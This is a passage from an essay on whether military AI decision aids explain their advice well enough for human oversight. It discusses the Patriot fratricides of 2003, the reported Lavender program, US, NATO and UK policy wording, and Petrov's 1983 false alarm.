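Dobbs and Saunders were more insistent in *Explanation Generation in Expert Systems* (1990), quoting a warning that expert systems must be open to interrogation if people are to avoid a series of disasters like Three Mile Island. The quoted passage also calls an unexplainable method of reasoning unsatisfactory even if it outperforms a human expert. It is striking that Saunders, a US Air Force captain, chose to cite this position. The position is hard to defend in general, because a commander who rejected a clearly more accurate method might kill more civilians.

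Dobbs and Saunders were building an explanation facility that engineers could add to an existing expert system without redesigning it. The system stored knowledge in a hierarchy of "frames", each describing a type of object, and a frame could inherit facts from the one above it. The facility recorded the order in which the rules ran and could identify which facts were inherited. If a program lists a convoy as armed, for example, an officer ought to know whether somebody saw weapons or the program applied a default because most convoys in its database are armed.

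Neither project's account of its explanations establishes whether they improved people's decisions. DARPA addressed that question more directly in its Explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021 and concentrated on learned models. In a 2021 retrospective, Gunning and colleagues, who included the programme's managers, reported that users preferred systems that explained their decisions. They also reported that explanations improved users' performance only if the task was hard enough for people to need help, and that the effort of interpreting explanations could make performance worse. Explanations were more helpful when the AI was wrong, particularly in unusual cases.

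The last finding is encouraging because it suggests that explanations can raise *s*, the chance of rejecting wrong advice. But the research teams mostly used tasks such as answering questions about images and playing strategy games, and many participants were members of the public recruited online. An image task doesn't reproduce the pressure on an air defence crew who believe a missile is coming towards them.

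### The Patriot crews in 2003

Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them and recommends which to shoot down. It can also fire automatically. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March one battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White, after the system misclassified his aircraft as a ballistic missile.

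A British board of inquiry investigated the loss of the Tornado. The Patriot battery's crew saw a symbol on their screen for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, apparently heading straight for them. They sent the electronic signal used to identify aircraft and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and fired in what they believed was self-defence.

The inquiry found that the system's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad, and the descending Tornado met them. Engineers had based the criteria on the many such missiles available worldwide, not on the threat from Iraq. The aircraft's identification equipment had probably failed without its crew knowing. The battery's own communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the Patriot crew had only limited information about the air traffic around them. Their training had concentrated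 on recognising threats, not false alarms.

A trace could have shown the crew why the symbol appeared, for example "descending towards you, fast, no reply". That description also fits a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder that is coming in to land nearby. A crew who read it and knew about the airbase might have hesitated, though it is hard to wait when the screen shows a missile about to hit you. The board thought that even a short delay would probably have saved the Tornado, because the system would have reclassified it as its path changed.

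A justification of the criteria would have been more useful before the war. An officer with time to review them could have asked why the rule covered missiles that Iraq was not known to possess, and had it narrowed. People have to do most of the reviewing in advance for very fast decisions in air defence, as they do for a reactor's automatic protection.

Independent evidence could have helped the crew more than either kind of explanation. A controller with a full picture of the airspace might have told them that a Tornado was on its way home. The reply to the identification signal was supposed to provide such a check, but a missing reply is weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile if the equipment sometimes fails.

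The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later reviewed Patriot's performance and noted that the system had engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties. If Patriot had mistaken the aircraft for a missile in just one sortie in 10,000, it would have given about four false warnings alongside the nine real ones, making 31% of its warnings false. The board also found that operators were trained to trust software that ran largely automatically. That approach would suit a heavy missile attack better than conditions with many friendly aircraft and few missiles.

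### Twenty seconds for each name

In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published the best-known allegation about AI-assisted targeting. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers described a program called Lavender, which they said marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Early in the war, they said, the army let staff treat the program's output almost as an order. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly checking that the person was a man. The officers said that the program was wrong about 10% of the time, and that nobody had to examine why it had chosen a person or look at the underlying intelligence.

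The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people eligible for attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law.

These accounts conflict, but part of the disagreement is about words. A database that combines sources and ranks people could function as an advisory system whatever the army calls it. The more important dispute is about what officers did in practice, which the public evidence doesn't settle. A directive that requires independent examination doesn't prove that tired officers carried one out, and accounts from six anonymous officers can't establish what happened throughout an army.

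If the officers' figures are right, the review could not have worked. A 10% error rate would mean about 3,700 people wrongly marked, though the army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list. Checking that a target is male catches a mistake only when the program has marked a woman, so *s* would be close to zero for a civilian man.

At 20 seconds each, reviewing all 37,000 names takes about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, it would take about 6,170 hours, roughly the work of 15 people for ten weeks. That is a large job, but an army could do it. In ten minutes, a reviewer might see that the program had connected a man to a militant group through a phone that used to belong to somebody else. An explanation would help her find that link quickly, but she would still need the phone company's records or another source to check it.

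### What military rules require

The EU's AI Act would not help her, because Article 2(3) excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The US, NATO and British rules all mention understanding in some form:

| Policy | Operative words | What people must be able to understand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US ethical principles (2020), "traceable" | "an appropriate understanding of the technology" | The technology and how people developed it |
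| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel" | The technologies and data sources in a weapon system |
| NATO principles (2021) | "appropriately understandable and transparent" | AI applications in general |
| UK principles (2022) | "and their outputs, must be appropriately understood" | AI systems and what they produce |

None of these principles clearly gives a commander the right to an explanation of each recommendation. The British principle comes closest because it mentions outputs and makes ways of understanding them an explicit part of system design. But an officer could arguably understand an output "appropriately" by knowing what it means and how often it is wrong. The American wording would allow a system that its engineers can explain in a laboratory but whose user sees only a symbol.

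The central requirement of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is that weapon systems let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that this phrase has no formal or agreed definition. American diplomats defended the vagueness in 2016, arguing that the right level of judgment depends on the situation. The vagueness is reasonable for a policy covering everything from ship defences to drones, but it gives an officer little to cite if she wants more information than a system provides.

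Other phrases are no more precise. British policy refers to "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's to "appropriate levels of judgment and care", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. An officer could satisfy either without seeing the reasons for a recommendation, at least on a lenient reading.

The directive applies to weapons, and a program that only recommends targets may not count as one. Just Security describes plans for AI agents that would combine incoming data and propose courses of action to commanders, and says it is unclear where they would fall under the Pentagon's definitions. The gap matters because these are the systems that commanders would most often ask, "Why this target?"

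The directive may change soon. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews. The deadline passed on 3 September, but no revised text seems to have become public by late October. The memorandum calls for military AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. It does not require that anyone be able to explain or trace a system's advice.

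The memorandum requires that commanders remain responsible. CFR's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* observes that it places accountability in the military chain of command instead of with outside regulators. But commanders have no new assurance that they will get the reasons they need to exercise that final responsibility.

Keeping a human in charge doesn't by itself require an explanation. An officer who presses "approve" after seeing only a name and a percentage is still in the loop. The older version of the directive did not require even that approval. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* notes that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy.

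The human role in targeting may shrink further. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved new targeting doctrine that envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes current practice as one in which a human initiates the action. A Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. The doctrine is partly a forecast, so the official's account of the present may be accurate.

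Someone who monitors a program needs explanations at least as much as someone who approves its strikes. If the program acts unless she stops it, she has to notice in time that something is wrong. Someone who must approve each strike can refuse until she understands the reasons, if her superiors allow it.

The doctrine also has new material on civilian harm. The Pentagon had recently announced an investigation into a strike that killed an estimated 120 children at an elementary school beside a naval base in Minab, Iran. Whether or not software played any part in that strike, an officer reviewing a target in such a place needs an explanation that makes clear whether the evidence concerns that particular building or only the compound next door.

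Some members of Congress want stronger rules. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force. The provision was still a proposal in June.

Existing policies also need people to carry them out. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from ten Pentagon AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's responsible AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten is a small sample of the more than 300 projects, and some of the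 ten were at an early stage. The tenets come from a memo and aren't strict rules.

The Pentagon office in charge of responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan were unfinished in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Military Times that the shortage could make it harder to teach service members about AI. Officers with less training would be less able to judge the explanations they read, even if every system's explanations were good.

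### Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the shift at a bunker south of Moscow. The system then reported four more launches and rated the reliability of its warning as high. Petrov's job was to tell his superiors what was happening, and he told them it was a false alarm. He didn't have the authority to launch anything.

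Petrov later gave several reasons, which the journalist David Hoffman recounts in *The Dead Hand*. Petrov expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, and he knew that the system was new and had had faults. The staff who watched the satellites' optical pictures saw no missile, though the light was poor. Ground radar showed nothing either, but any missiles had probably not yet risen above the horizon. He was far from certain, and later put the chances of a real attack at about even.

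Investigators concluded that sunlight reflected from high clouds had caused the false alarm. Petrov's screen showed the word "launch", but the satellites' sensors had detected only bright spots. An explanation that described the measurement, such as "bright spots over a missile base, seen by one satellite", would have made his doubt more specific. He could have asked where the sun was and whether another satellite had detected the same spots. The indicator light at Three Mile Island had a similar fault.

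A fluent justification might have done harm. A program could have described the five missiles as consistent with a limited strike on Soviet command posts. Such a strike makes strategic sense, so the explanation would have removed Petrov's best reason for doubt and lowered *s* without adding any evidence.

Petrov's knowledge of the system's faults probably mattered more than any account of its reasoning that night. To use invented figures, suppose the chance of a real attack on any given night was 1 in 10,000, and that a real attack would always set off the alarm. If the system also raised a false alarm on one night in 200, the chance that an alarm was real would be about 2%. It would fall to 1% if the optical staff, who could expect to see half of all real launches, saw nothing. But if Petrov had believed that false alarms happened only once in 100,000 nights, the same calculation would have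 given 91% after the alarm and 83% after the staff saw nothing. This is why a warning officer needs an honest record of a system's false alarms.

Ground radars still detected no missiles, and this independent evidence confirmed Petrov's judgment, but it arrived too late to guide him. Some historians think Soviet leaders would have waited for the radars, so it is unclear how close the world came to war. Petrov's superiors later reprimanded him for failing to keep his logbook during the alarm, which is unlikely to have encouraged other officers to question a warning.

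Petrov understood his system's weaknesses and had an idea of what a real attack would look like, while the Patriot crew had been trained mainly to recognise threats. Crews can be taught what Petrov knew, which is a better lesson to draw from his case than his decision to wait. People remember him because he was right, but a crew who habitually waited would sometimes be hit by a real missile.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

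On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was an important joint statement by two nuclear powers, but it isn't a treaty, includes no way to check compliance, and doesn't cover explanation.

A president could have full control of the decision and still depend on a program that nobody can question. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and detection, assessment and briefing use up much of that time. If an AI system combined the satellite and radar data into a single message that an attack was under way, the president could reject it but would have almost no basis for doing so.

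The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review addressed part of this problem by promising to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends this promise to officers who do the job Petrov did. The promise doesn't guarantee that they will see the measurements behind a warning or receive satellite and radar data as separate sources.

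The UN has concentrated on autonomous weapons more generally. Its New Agenda for Peace called for a binding treaty on fully autonomous weapons by 2026, and a group of government experts was still discussing draft text in 2025. Just Security attributes the lack of a treaty partly to disagreement about how to define these weapons. Even a ban on weapons that choose their own targets would not cover a missile-warning program, which only advises.
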